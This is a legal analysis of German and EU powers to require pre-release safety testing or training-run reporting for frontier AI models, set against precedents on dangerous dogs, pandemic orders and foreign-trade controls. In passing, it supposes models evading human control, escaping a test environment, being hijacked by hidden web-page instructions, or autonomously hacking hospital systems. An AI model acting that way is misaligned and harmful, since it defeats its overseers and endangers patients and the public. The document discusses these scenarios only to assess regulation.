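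Baden-Württemberg's higher administrative court in Mannheim rejects the majority view and requires a special statute. Ibler agrees. He argues that the general clause requires harm to be probable, whereas a suspected danger means only that harm may be probable. Extending the clause by analogy, in his view, would violate the reservation of statute. He also points to the many provisions that parliaments have written for suspected dangers. Under the Federal Soil Protection Act, for example, an authority can order an investigation if there are concrete signs of contamination. A food law in Baden-Württemberg lets officials make a company test a product they suspect of breaking the rules. These provisions would hardly have been necessary if the general clause already covered such cases. A teaching text from the Universität Heidelberg takes the same position.

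One objection is that the police must be able to do their job before everything is clear. Anonymous bomb threats are the standard example, because more than 90 percent are false but the police still have to clear the building. Ibler thinks the sliding scale solves most serious cases, since a grave enough threat already counts as a danger. For recurring cases such as bomb threats, he wants parliament to write a rule. He also allows a rare exception where suspicion could itself be a concrete danger to the functioning of the police, if a new kind of threat made it impossible for them to protect the public without interfering with somebody's rights.

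A frontier model's novelty is not enough for that exception, which requires an actual suspicion in a particular case and covers problems that the state cannot otherwise handle. German regulators can at least ask developers for access, and parliament can pass a law. A court would probably want to know why neither was possible in time.

Even the majority view would support only a narrower testing order than the sample. In the case of the leaked pathogen summary from the table, the authority could try to justify access to the model and a short delay while biologists check whether the instructions work. If they had the answer after five days, the delay would have to end because nothing would be left to investigate. The sample order runs for 30 days and also covers hacking and loss of control. If the only suspicion concerns biology, most of the order would serve to look for new suspicions rather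 than investigate the existing one.

Hartmann adds a distinction that is awkward for AI regulators. He uses "suspected danger" only for gaps in knowledge that somebody can close, at least in principle. The official does not know what is in the barrel, but a laboratory can find out. With some new technologies, nobody has the experience needed to predict harm, and there are only theoretical models. Hartmann calls this a risk and assigns it to precaution, where police law does not apply at all. (Not everybody draws the line there. Ibler also speaks of a suspected danger when general scientific knowledge is missing.)

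Model evaluations fall on both sides of Hartmann's line. Evaluators can determine in an afternoon whether a model can break into a certain type of server. No agreed test exists for whether it would evade human control after a year of ordinary use, so a 30-day evaluation might leave the authority knowing little more than it did before. The argument for an investigation is therefore strongest for hacking and weakest for loss of control, the risk that many people who want compulsory tests worry about most.

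### The dangerous-dogs ruling

The most important precedent against using general police powers for uncertain risks concerns pit bulls. In June 2000 two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg, and the German states quickly introduced new rules on dogs. Lower Saxony issued an ordinance on 5 July, using the general power to make ordinances in its danger-prevention act.

Under the ordinance, people could no longer keep or breed bull terriers, American Staffordshire terriers or pit bulls, except commercially. Someone who already had such a dog could apply to keep it, but the dog had to pass a temperament test and the owner had to prove their suitability and knowledge. Even if the dog passed, the owner had to have it sterilised and keep it leashed and muzzled in public. If it failed because it was exceptionally aggressive and a serious danger to people, it had to be put down. For a second group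 of breeds, including Rottweilers and Dobermanns, the ordinance generally required only a leash and a muzzle.

Several owners sued. The higher administrative court in Lüneburg struck down important parts of the ordinance in 2001, partly because owners of dogs in the first group could not avoid the ban by proving that their dog was harmless, and partly because the ordinance left out German shepherds, which also had a record of attacks. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed the result on 3 July 2002 (6 CN 8.01 and parallel cases), but on the more basic ground that the ministry had no statutory authority to make these rules.

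The research service of the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz set out the judges' reasoning in *Rechtmäßigkeit der Kampfundeverordnung* (2002). An ordinance under the general power requires an abstract danger. The judges accepted that some breeds were suspected of being genetically more aggressive. But scientists disagreed about how much breed contributed compared with training, the owner's competence and the situation in which a dog bites, and there were no meaningful statistics or genetic studies to settle the matter. The judges concluded that the ministry had acted on a suspicion, which could not justify general restrictions on people's freedom.

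The seriousness of dog attacks did not exempt the ministry from this requirement. The judges allowed it some leeway in deciding how probable harm had to be, especially if the harm would be severe, but none in deciding whether the available knowledge established a danger at all. They said expressly that a suspicion was not enough, even where serious harm threatened.

AI regulators cannot justify an order merely by pointing to a conceivable catastrophe. Under the sliding scale, a tiny probability is enough if the harm would be enormous, but the authority must still show where its estimate of that probability comes from. It would have a very good case if data showed that one in a thousand releases of a certain kind led to a deadly epidemic, but not if experts merely could not rule out an epidemic, because it would then have no estimate. If no estimate were required, the police could regulate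 anything for which somebody can imagine a sufficiently terrible outcome.

The judges held that parliament must decide what to do about poorly understood risks, because the decision involves weighing the interests of different groups. Parliament normally does this by authorising "precaution" as well as the averting of danger, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act and the Genetic Engineering Act. The Lower Saxony act authorised only the averting of danger. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) later summarised this case law in its own decision on dogs and noted two further rulings to the same effect from December 2002.

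The states then legislated. Land Nordrhein-Westfalen (2002) enacted a dog act on 18 December, less than six months after the ruling, with provisions on permits, owners' duties and particular breeds. The purpose clause in Land Niedersachsen's *Niedersächsisches Hundegesetz* (2011) covers both preventing and averting dangers. The service in Mainz thought it would be enough for the parliament to authorise precautions, and that a ministry could then list breeds by ordinance.

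Some state courts took a different view from the ruling. A year earlier, the constitutional court of Rhineland-Palatinate had upheld a similar breed list. The court held that the ministry could choose between competing expert opinions if the ministry had studied the literature reliably and its choice was not obviously wrong. Bavaria's constitutional court also allowed rules based on breed if there were factual signs that breed contributed to the danger. The research service in Mainz noted that the federal judges had not disclosed the source of their knowledge about dogs.

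This disagreement matters for AI because AI experts are divided too. Under the approach taken in Rhineland-Palatinate, a ministry could adopt the view of the more worried researchers and regulate. But a company suing in the administrative courts would rely on the federal ruling, which rests on principles of the Basic Law that apply in every state.

### Are untested models like pit bulls?

An AI model's compute, like a dog's breed, is easy to establish but only a rough proxy for the feared behaviour. A rule that treats every model above 10^25 operations as dangerous would infer danger from that proxy, as the Lower Saxony ordinance did from breed.

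Regulators are in one respect in a weaker position with AI than they were with dangerous dogs. Everyone agreed that dogs sometimes kill people, and the dispute was about which dogs were dangerous. For the gravest AI risks, such as a man-made epidemic, experts also disagree about whether and how the harm would occur.

But a regulator has one argument that the dog ministry lacked. Suppose a developer's last model could find and exploit unknown flaws in common software, and the new one comes from the same training process with ten times the compute. The new model can very likely do this too. That prediction rests on experience with a close predecessor, which is far better evidence about a model than a breed list is about an individual dog. A court might well accept it as a sufficient diagnosis of the model's *capability*. The authority would still have to show that releasing the model would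 probably lead to harm despite the developer's safeguards, and the peaceful use of the predecessor might be evidence against that.

The regulator can also cite the ruling's remark about temperament tests. The judges said that investigating a suspected danger could, at most, justify making owners of certain breeds have their dogs tested, provided that dogs that passed faced no further requirements. The ordinance required a muzzle even after a dog passed. The testing order seems to fit the judges' condition better, since it lets the developer release the model after 30 days.

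This is only a remark, and "at most" suggests that the judges did not want to commit themselves. It also assumes there is already a reason to suspect the group. For dogs, there were at least records showing that certain breeds were involved in attacks more often than their numbers would suggest. An AI regulator would need comparable evidence about the models it wants to test. It would also have to explain why a developer cannot sell its product before the test when a dog owner can keep the animal at home.

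Later cases show how strictly courts can insist on evidence. In 2011 the city of Constance banned people from bringing glass bottles to parts of the shore of Lake Constance if they intended to stay and drink there. The court in Mannheim struck the ban down in July 2012 because the city had no reliable figures on injuries or on the amount of glass, even though broken glass on a beach obviously cuts feet. Hartmann criticises the judges for going further than the dogs ruling required. If he is right, a court elsewhere might require less evidence, but an authority that wants to regulate AI without any record of harm should not count on that.

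### The pandemic precedent

The best precedent for regulators is from the spring of 2020, when state governments closed restaurants, schools and shops within a few weeks and restricted whom people could meet. They relied mainly on a general clause in section 28 of the Infection Protection Act, which allowed the authorities to take "necessary protective measures" against communicable diseases. Section 32 let state governments do the same by ordinance. Parliament amended section 28 in March, but it did not add section 28a, which listed measures against COVID-19 and linked them to infection rates, until November.

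A regulator would argue that if a few general words in a statute could support closing a country's restaurants, they can surely support delaying one piece of software for 30 days.

The Federal Administrative Court decided the main cases on 22 November 2022. One concerned a Saxon ordinance that applied from 20 April to 3 May 2020. It allowed people to be in public only alone, with their partner or household, or with one other person, apart from visits under custody arrangements. It also closed sports facilities and limited restaurants to takeaway and delivery. A resident argued that the general clause did not allow measures against the whole population and that golf courses could safely have stayed open.

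The court rejected the challenge to the state government's infection-control measures, holding that "necessary protective measures" could include orders to everybody, whether or not they might be infected (reprinted in Landesanwaltschaft Bayern, *Infektionsschutzrecht*, 2023). It found that the clause was definite enough and that parliament had not left too much to the executive. The state government could rely on the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health institute, much as it would on an expert witness. It also had some leeway in judging whether a measure would work, because scientists still knew little about the virus.

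That leeway would be temporary, because parliament may have to write more specific rules once knowledge of the pathogen has improved, suitable ways to measure the threat exist, and there is enough evidence about which countermeasures work. The judges called this point Kodifikationsreife, roughly "readiness for codification", and found that COVID-19 had not reached it by early May 2020. The plaintiff had argued that any transitional period for parliament had already ended by the time of the ordinance.

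A measure could have a valid legal basis and still be unlawful. On the same day, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht found Bavaria's early ban on leaving home without good reason disproportionate. Bavaria's health minister nonetheless welcomed the decision in a Bayerische Staatsregierung press release because it confirmed that the state could address protective measures to the general public without infringing parliament's reserved powers. In *Untersagung von Versammlungen anlässlich der Corona-Pandemie* (2023), the court also accepted the clause as a basis for banning assemblies in Saxony but found the ban disproportionate.

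The dogs ruling is compatible with the pandemic rulings because the scientific uncertainty concerned different things. In April 2020 nobody seriously doubted that the virus was spreading and killing people, but the authorities did not know which measures would stop it. In the dogs case, it was uncertain whether particular breeds were dangerous at all. Taken together, the rulings give the executive some room to experiment with its response to a danger, but only once the danger is established.

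The clause in the Infection Protection Act also differs from the one in a police act. Parliament wrote the Infection Protection Act to fight communicable diseases, so it had at least decided that the state should act against them, whereas a police act contains no such decision about AI.

To extend the pandemic rulings to AI, a court would first need evidence of an established danger, such as a series of serious attacks traced to a certain kind of model. It would also need to find that parliament had no realistic chance to respond. That would be difficult, because the government told parliament in July 2025 that it planned no national rules on AI models, and parliament passed the KI-MIG a year later. By contrast, the states had less than three months between the first German COVID-19 case and the Saxon ordinance. A court may treat a gap that parliament has left open for years as a decision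 that police officials have no authority to correct.

A regulator could use the general clause on the ground that the science of model evaluation is too immature for legislation, but only after an event that made the danger plain and left the remedy unclear, such as an AI system spreading through hospital networks. Otherwise, tests that are too unreliable for parliament to write rules around are probably also too unreliable to prove a danger. Even after such an event, the measures would have to be temporary, and the authority would have to keep checking whether they were still needed. Parliament would be expected to legislate within months.

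### A dangerous model and a routine duty

Suppose a developer in Munich plans to publish a model as a free download on Friday. It has sent the BSI its own test results. In 46 of 50 attempts without human help, the model broke into a replica of a control system that 60 German hospitals use. The control system's manufacturer needs 12 days to repair the flaw.

This is very probably a concrete danger. The tests supply the diagnosis, and the prognosis is not difficult: criminals already attack hospitals, the download will be available to all of them, and patients could die. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. The competent Bavarian authority could therefore prohibit the release under its general clause, unless a more specific law or the AI Act stood in the way. (Foreign trade orders are a separate federal instrument with their own conditions.)

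The developer could argue that the hackers are the disturbers and that it has merely published software. The authority would answer that the release itself gives them a proven tool. If a court sided with the developer, the authority could still try the emergency rules for bystanders, but these require an imminent disturbance that the authority cannot prevent in another way, and the state might owe compensation.

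The order would also have to be proportionate. A 12-day delay would be easy to justify, but a 30-day delay would not be if the hospitals were safe after 12. If the developer could remove the ability or offer the model only through a monitored online service, the authority would have to consider these alternatives. This order is not much like the testing order, because the authority already has the test results and uses them to delay a release. It has them only because the developer shared them, and the general clause would have been of little help if the developer had kept them secret.

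An authority could not use its general powers to make every frontier developer report each training run above 10^25 operations. An individual order requires a concrete danger, and a training run on a company's own computers does not normally threaten anybody. A general ordinance requires an abstract danger, so the authority would have to show that runs of this size typically lead to harm. It wants the reports because it does not know which runs deserve attention. That is a sensible reason for a reporting duty, but it is a precautionary one, and under the dogs ruling only parliament can decide to take precautions. A routine testing duty for all new models fails for the same reason.

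The general clause has no lower threshold for small burdens either, so the police could demand the same figures only in an unusual case. For instance, if somebody had stolen a dangerous model and was offering copies online, investigators might need the date of the training run to identify the version.

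## Powers in existing German statutes

Since the general police powers cannot support a routine testing or reporting duty, a regulator would need a more specific law. The Bundestag has passed statutes on AI products, IT security and foreign trade, and German authorities also enforce the EU's data protection regulation. All of these give regulators powers that can hurt a company. To use one, a regulator has to show that it is the right authority, that the law covers the developer, that the conditions for using the power are met, and that the law authorizes the measure it wants to take.

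### The KI-MIG covers systems

The KI-MIG is Germany's only statute specifically about supervising AI products. It is Article 1 of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, which was published in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July 2026 (BGBl. 2026 I No. 223) and took effect the next day.

Section 2 keeps the draft's division of work between the BNetzA, BaFin and the Länder. The bodies that already check products such as medical devices also check the AI in them. These authorities can act against companies that provide, import, sell or use AI systems.

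Section 1 limits the act to AI *systems*, so it does not cover models as such. The government stated this explicitly in its reasons for the bill. Under the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), only the European Commission supervises compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The German authorities check compliance with the rules on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency.

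A frontier developer usually also sells a system, such as a chatbot, so the BNetzA might try to regulate the model by regulating the chatbot. The AI Office also has a role where one company makes both the model and the system. But even if the BNetzA were responsible, it could only check the chatbot against the rules for systems, such as the rule that users must be able to tell they are talking to a machine, which doesn't prevent a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen.

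The BNetzA gains some indirect access to a model when another company builds on it. For example, a Hamburg firm might use a frontier model in a tool that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The BNetzA can then demand the firm's technical documents, test the tool and take it off the market if it breaks the rules. The agency may learn something about how the model treats applicants, but it is not entitled to examine the model's hacking capabilities, because they are irrelevant to whether the tool complies.

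### What section 11 allows

Most of the KI-MIG's enforcement powers come from an older EU law, Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance, which national authorities use for products such as toys and machines. Section 11 gives the German authorities the powers in Articles 14 and 16 of that regulation and those in the AI Act. The authorities may:

- demand documents, technical specifications and data, including access to embedded software where they need it to check compliance;
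- inspect products without notice and enter business premises;
- buy samples, under a false name if necessary, and take them apart to find out how they work;
- order a company to end a violation or remove a risk;
- restrict or prohibit sales, or order a recall, if the company fails to act.

Section 11 allows inspectors to enter premises only during business hours unless there is an urgent danger. It also allows them to use outside helpers for technical work, and to inspect and test a system remotely through a programming interface or other technical means.

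Article 16 includes a measure that seems to suit the testing order. An authority may set "prior conditions" for making a product available on the market, but only after establishing that the product breaks the applicable rules or is liable to endanger users' health or safety in foreseeable use. If the BNetzA found that the Hamburg tool rejected older applicants because the firm had never checked it for this, it could require a proper test before a relaunch, but it could not impose the same condition on every recruitment tool merely because some might have the same fault.

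The federal government describes this kind of supervision as after-the-fact market surveillance. An authority can choose a product for inspection on its own initiative, but the company can sell the product without waiting for the inspection. The government also wrote that the act created no new duties for business, because companies' duties came directly from the AI Act. A statute whose drafters understood it this way is unlikely to contain a 30-day waiting period for frontier models.

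Under Section 14, a provider that wants to test certain high-risk systems under real-world conditions must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the provider has heard nothing after 30 days, the law treats the test as approved and the provider may start. This is close to the reverse of the testing order, because the provider decides to run the test and carries it out itself.

Section 20 comes closest to the reporting order. Before selling a high-risk system for critical infrastructure, the provider must enter itself and the system in a non-public register at the BNetzA. This duty applies to a finished system with a particular use, whereas the reporting order concerns a training run whose eventual uses may be unknown.

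A ministry could not fill these gaps by ordinance. The KI-MIG authorises the digital ministry to make ordinances only about AI sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under an authority's supervision. The clause in § 11 that leaves powers under other provisions "unaffected" preserves existing powers but adds none, so the BNetzA would need to find the power in another law.

### Microsoft's objections to remote enforcement

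In a position paper on the draft, Microsoft (2026) objected most directly to remote access under § 11. The company feared that authorities working on a live system could interrupt services or see data unrelated to the case. It wanted authorities to coordinate with the operator beforehand, stay within a defined scope and use secure connections.

Microsoft also complained that the draft set no security checks or confidentiality rules for outside helpers, who might see a model's architecture or customers' data. A company active in several sectors could face several authorities with the same powers, so Microsoft asked for one lead authority. It warned that the power to demand documents wherever they are stored could conflict with other countries' data rules.

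These objections mostly concern how authorities would use their powers. The worry about interruptions depends a lot on the type of access. An evaluator who sends a chatbot a few thousand questions through its ordinary interface uses it much like a business customer, and a large provider should be able to handle the traffic. Someone who inspects the software behind the interface could do more damage. The worry about helpers seems stronger, because one careless contractor could leak something the company cannot make secret again.

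The Bundestag's digital committee recommended adopting § 11 unchanged. The amendments in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) deal with other sections. The published act still permits access through "programming interfaces" without Microsoft's safeguards, although the AI Act's general confidentiality rules apply. The government considered the provision on remote access a clarification. The AI Act already allowed authorities to inspect remotely "as appropriate", and the government wanted to remove any doubt about when they could.

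A future testing statute could borrow the wording of § 11, because evaluators would need remote access to a frontier model. But § 11 describes how the authorities may use their powers over systems, so a better technical method does not extend those powers to models.

Microsoft also objected, without success, that companies would have to obey BaFin's orders at once, even while contesting them. The final act keeps this rule for BaFin and for some orders about radio equipment and medical devices. It has no such rule for the BNetzA's ordinary AI cases, so an objection there suspends the order, as it usually does.

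The BNetzA's resources under the act are also modest. The Bundesregierung calculated that the agency would need about 33 posts for its specialist tasks and about ten more for support. It also expected the agency to need outside experts, because its staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialised AI skills. Under § 15, a provider that withholds certain information about a high-risk system can be fined up to €50,000, a small sum for a frontier developer.

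### Conditions for inspectors

Under § 3(3) of the KI-MIG, an authority may grant a permission "subject to conditions or obligations", limit its duration, and reserve the right to revoke it or add obligations later. German lawyers call these terms ancillary conditions (Nebenbestimmungen).

The permission is for conformity assessment bodies, which check whether high-risk systems meet the AI Act's requirements before they go on sale. An authority could, for instance, allow a technical inspection company to assess biometric systems on condition that it hires another specialist. The authority can impose this condition because it has the power to grant the permission. A frontier developer does not need the BNetzA's permission to release a model, so the agency has no decision to attach a condition to.

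Section 3(3) is also evidence against reading such a power into the rest of the act. The German government said the provision created the "necessary legal basis" for the permission and gave the authorities discretion to add conditions. If the drafters thought they needed an express rule for the inspectors, an unwritten power to impose conditions on developers is very hard to defend.

### The BSI's power to examine products

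The BSI Act is more promising than the KI-MIG because it lets the BSI examine technology that is not yet on sale. The Bundestag rewrote the act in 2025, and the new version took effect on 6 December, according to SZA's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026). Lexmea's *BSIG 2025* lists the BSI's tasks and powers under §§ 3 to 27. The examination power, formerly § 7a, is now § 14.

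Only the BSI may use this investigative power, which lets it examine IT products and systems that are on the market or intended for the market, as far as this serves certain of its tasks. It may also demand all necessary information from the manufacturer, including technical details. The BSI does not have to prove a danger first, which makes this power much easier to use than a police clause. A manufacturer that refuses to answer risks a fine, and the BSI may tell the public about the refusal.

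The provision could cover a frontier model only if the model is an IT product. The version of the act in force from 2021 defined IT products as software, hardware and components that process information. A court would probably treat a released model as a product, or at least as part of an IT system. A developer could argue that a model's parameters are only a file of numbers, which does nothing until another program runs it. This argument seems weak, because companies sell the parameters together with the software, or sell access to both, and customers buy them because they process information.

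The words "intended for the market" also help, because they should cover a model whose release date the developer has announced. They do not cover a model that the company keeps for its own researchers. The case is harder when a developer has finished training a model but not yet decided what to do with it. The BSI would need some sign of a planned release, such as an announcement or offers to customers.

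Cybersecurity tests fit the purpose of § 14 fairly well. The BSI could examine whether hidden instructions on a web page can take over a model that reads it, which is an ordinary product weakness. It is less clear whether the BSI could test a model's ability to attack other people's computers, because the act traditionally concerns how well a product protects information, and a model without defects can still help attackers. The BSI could answer that it cannot advise and warn the public about IT security without knowing what attackers can buy. A court might accept this, especially after the Hugging Face incident. A test of pathogen instructions would be much harder to justify on IT security grounds.

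### Does examining include delaying?

Even for hacking tests, § 14 does not oblige a manufacturer to postpone a release until the BSI has finished testing. If the BSI needs 30 days and the developer releases the model after three, the BSI can continue its examination while the model is on the market.

The BSI probably cannot make the developer hand over the model either. Parliament introduced the examination power in 2015, mainly to give the BSI legal certainty when it took products apart. The government explained at the time that the provision covered products a manufacturer had announced but not yet put on sale, but that it created no right to carry out examinations at the manufacturer's premises. The BSI was supposed to obtain the product first. It can easily get a router once it is in the shops, but it has no means of getting an unreleased model, even though it is allowed to examine one.

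An official probably could not get around this by treating access to the model as part of the duty to provide "all necessary information". Answering a question about a product differs from letting somebody operate it for a month. The wording distinguishes examination from information, and the 2015 explanation suggests that parliament intended this distinction. A developer could also point out that § 11 of the KI-MIG expressly provides for remote access, while § 14 of the BSI Act does not.

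The same duty is more useful for something like the reporting order. When the BSI examines an announced model, it could ask the developer how much compute it used and when it trained the model. The BSI would have to explain why it needs to know, perhaps because the amount of compute helps it decide how thoroughly to test. These are not the most obvious technical details for a security examination, but a short, well-reasoned request would have a fair chance in court.

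This would still be a request about one product, whereas the reporting order covers every large training run. A report may fall due before training has finished, and the developer may later abandon the model. With no product to examine, the BSI cannot need the information for an examination. A broad old provision can sometimes support a mild new measure, as in the spelling reform case, but the measure still has to fit the provision's wording.

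Other BSI powers have different targets. Under § 17, the BSI may order providers of digital services to fix inadequate security that seriously endangers many users' systems. This could apply to a chatbot that is easy to hack, but not to a well-secured chatbot that helps criminals hack other systems. Under § 18, the BSI may require manufacturers to help deal with serious security incidents at important companies. This power requires an incident, or a need to prevent one, at those companies, so it cannot justify a general test before release.

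Pending legislation would change little. The cybersecurity bill of June 2026 is meant to help the BSI and the federal police detect and stop large attacks, according to its text on the Bundestag's server. In its comments on the bill, Bitkom (2026) discusses changes to §§ 11, 15, 16, 17, 31 and 50 of the BSI Act and a new § 16a, but no change to § 14. The Cyber Resilience Act, which takes full effect on 11 December 2027 according to the Bundestag, would mainly give the BSI more power to act against a model because it is vulnerable, rather than because it is capable.

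### The power to warn

Section 13 of the BSI Act allows the BSI to warn the public about malware, data leaks and vulnerabilities in IT products, and to publish information about products' security features. If it has sufficient evidence of a danger to IT security, it may name the product and its manufacturer. It normally has to inform the manufacturer beforehand.

The best-known use concerned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BSI recommended replacing Kaspersky's software. Antivirus programs have deep access to a computer, and the BSI feared that the Russian state could force the company to misuse that access or exploit it without the company's knowledge. The BSI had not found a fault in the code itself. Kaspersky sought an urgent court order and lost, first in Cologne and then in April 2022 before the higher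 administrative court in Münster. The judges accepted that, for this kind of product, doubts about the manufacturer's reliability could amount to a vulnerability.

The decision gives the BSI considerable room to warn about an AI model whose developer is exposed to pressure from a hostile government. It gives less support for a warning about a model that works as advertised but is very good at hacking. Such a model is not obviously "vulnerable", and it is not malware in the usual sense, because its purpose is not to damage computers. The BSI would take less legal risk by publishing its test results as information about the model's security features.

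Like the wine list, a BSI warning leaves the company free to sell, and the BSI could not use the threat of a warning to obtain a 30-day delay. It also cannot issue a detailed warning about a model it has been unable to test.

### Individual orders under the Foreign Trade Act

The Foreign Trade Act (Außenwirtschaftsgesetz) permits more drastic measures than the other laws. Under § 6, the federal economics ministry may restrict transactions and other conduct in foreign trade, or order a company to take action. It normally needs the agreement of the Foreign Office and the finance ministry. It may act only if there is a danger "in the individual case" to an interest the act protects, such as Germany's essential security interests or public security. An order lapses after six months unless the government puts the restriction into an ordinance.

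In 2022 the ministry used § 6 to put Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom, under state control. The subsidiary owned important gas storage facilities and trading businesses. At the end of March, Gazprom gave it up in a transfer whose final beneficiaries were unclear, and the new owner ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the ministry transferred the voting rights to the BNetzA, which became trustee until 30 September and could replace the managers and give them instructions.

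Gazprom Germania is a good precedent for emergency action under § 6 but a poor one for permanent supervision. Putting a regulator in charge of an entire gas company may seem far more drastic than delaying one AI model by 30 days, but the ministry was responding to a particular event that threatened the gas supply within weeks. It also relied on § 6 only briefly. In May parliament amended the Energy Security Act to expressly allow trusteeships over energy companies, and in June the government moved the arrangement onto that basis.

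For AI, the ministry would first need a foreign trade transaction. Foreign trade includes services, so it covers an American developer that offers its model to German customers from servers in California, but not a Munich developer selling to a Stuttgart carmaker. If the Munich company released its model for download worldwide, § 6 might reach the foreign downloads but not the German ones, so it would do little to protect German hospitals. For offers from another EU country, the ministry would also have to respect the freedom to provide services.

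The ministry would then need to show a danger in the individual case, much as under police law. Courts tend to give the government more leeway on foreign and security policy than they give local authorities on public safety, but the ministry would still need facts about the model. If intelligence indicated that a foreign group was about to use a new model to attack German power stations, the ministry could probably stop the cross-border service for a few weeks. Because § 6 also covers duties to act, the ministry might be able to require the developer to cooperate in an examination necessary to end the danger. It could not order an examination merely to find out whether a danger existed.

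The reporting order fails at an earlier step, because a training run on the company's own computers is not foreign trade, even if the developer later sells the model abroad. Authorities can demand information to check compliance with foreign trade law, but they would need a rule in that law that the training run might break.

Foreign trade law mentions dangerous AI in one place, its rules on foreign investment. An investor from outside the EU must notify the ministry if it wants to acquire at least 20 percent of a German company that develops certain AI products, including some that could carry out automated cyberattacks. To protect public order or security, the ministry may prohibit the purchase or impose conditions, which could conceivably include keeping the model's parameters in Germany. The ministry can use these powers only when an investor is trying to buy into the developer.

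### How the United States used export controls

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes how the American government used trade law to achieve something close to the testing order. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

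The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will think carefully before declining a voluntary test.

A German ministry would find this hard to copy. American export law centres on a licensing system that the Commerce Department can extend to new items and recipients, whereas § 6 requires the German ministry to first identify a danger in an individual case. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. A developer could challenge a German order in an administrative court, which would ask for the facts behind it.

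The American measure put pressure on Anthropic's worldwide business because the leading American developers export their models from the United States. Germany mostly imports such models, so a German measure would put pressure mainly on German customers. Germany could cut its own companies off from a model for a few weeks, but users elsewhere would keep it, and criminals abroad could still use it to attack German targets.

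The ministry also could not use the threat of a § 6 order to pressure developers into accepting safety conditions, unless it had evidence of a danger that would justify the order.

### Data protection orders

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after the company had added privacy information, ways to object to data processing and an age check.

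The Italian authority used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies directly in Germany. Most of the German authorities that enforce the GDPR against private companies belong to the Länder. They may demand information, carry out audits, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. If a company breaks the rules, they may order it to comply, or restrict or ban its processing of personal data. When a company's main European establishment is in Dublin, the Irish authority normally takes the lead, and a German authority can act alone only in limited cases, such as when the matter is urgent.

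These powers are broad, but the authority may use them only to enforce data protection law. It can ask whether a developer had a legal basis for training on people's online posts, whether the model reveals private addresses, and whether users can have false statements about themselves corrected. It cannot use these powers to stop a model from providing a recipe for a pathogen or source code for an attack on a waterworks, because neither contains personal data.

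Almost every frontier developer has probably trained on personal data, so a ban on processing could stop almost any model. But the authority could make safety tests a condition of lifting the ban only if they remedied the data protection violation, which a biological test would not do. If the authority's real aim were general AI safety, it would be misusing its discretion, and a court could annul the order even if the developer had broken the GDPR.

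Authorities have also disagreed about whether a data protection order can apply to the model itself. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, because it contains only numerical relationships between pieces of words. If so, a violation during training would not automatically make the finished model unlawful. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's authorities work together, called instead for a case-by-case assessment of whether somebody could extract personal data from a model, and it mentioned deleting the model as a possible remedy. The Board's view puts developers at greater risk, but an order against them would still be based on protecting personal data.

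The GDPR also has a kind of waiting period. Before a company starts processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, it must assess the effects. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, it must consult the authority, which has up to eight weeks to give written advice and may extend this by six. This is longer than the wait under the testing order. But the company makes the initial assessment, and most developers will conclude that their safeguards are good enough. The consultation also concerns the planned use of personal data, so the authority could not use the eight weeks to check whether the model can escape from its test environment, unless that was relevant to keeping personal data secure.

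An authority investigating a particular model may ask when the developer trained it and on what data. The number of computing operations used in training will rarely matter, though it might help an expert estimate how much the model memorised. An order imposing a standing duty to report every large training run, including runs that use no personal data, would be unrelated to the authority's work.

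| Law and authority | Whom it reaches | Trigger | Main measures | Testing order | Reporting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KI-MIG § 11: mainly the BNetzA | Companies that provide, import, sell or use AI systems | A compliance check; for restrictions, a violation or a risk | Documents, remote inspection, sales bans | No: covers systems, and companies need not wait | No |
| BSI Act § 14: BSI | Manufacturers of IT products and systems | An examination that serves the BSI's tasks | Examination, demands for technical information | No: no delay and probably no right to the unreleased model | No, but perhaps single questions about an announced model |
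| BSI Act § 13: BSI | Manufacturers, through public statements | A vulnerability or other security matter; to name a product, evidence of a danger | Warnings and product information | No | No |
| Foreign Trade Act § 6: economics ministry | Companies engaged in foreign trade | A danger in the individual case to security or another protected interest | Restrictions and duties to act, for up to six months | Only a narrower version in an emergency | No |
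| GDPR Article 58: data protection authorities | Companies that process personal data | An investigation; for restrictions, normally a data protection violation | Information, audits, processing bans | No: only tests related to personal data | No, but perhaps single questions in an investigation |

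## The EU AI Act as the source of authority

None of the German statutes supports either sample order for frontier models in general. The AI Act comes much closer. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10^25 training operations, and the Commission can demand access to a model and test it. But the Act gives these powers to the Commission, not to German regulators, and developers do not have to wait for a test before they release a model.

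### Why an EU regulation is enough in Germany

As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in Germany under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), so the Bundestag does not have to enact it. A directive, by contrast, instructs member states to change their own laws. If Germany fails to do so, a German authority cannot impose obligations on a company based on the directive alone.

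German courts accept an EU regulation as a sufficient legal basis. For example, a data protection authority can rely on Article 58 of the GDPR alone to stop a company from processing personal data. The constitutional basis for this is Article 23 of the Basic Law, which lets Germany transfer sovereign powers to the EU by statute. The Bundestag did this when it approved the EU treaties, so a regulation's authority still comes indirectly from a German statute.

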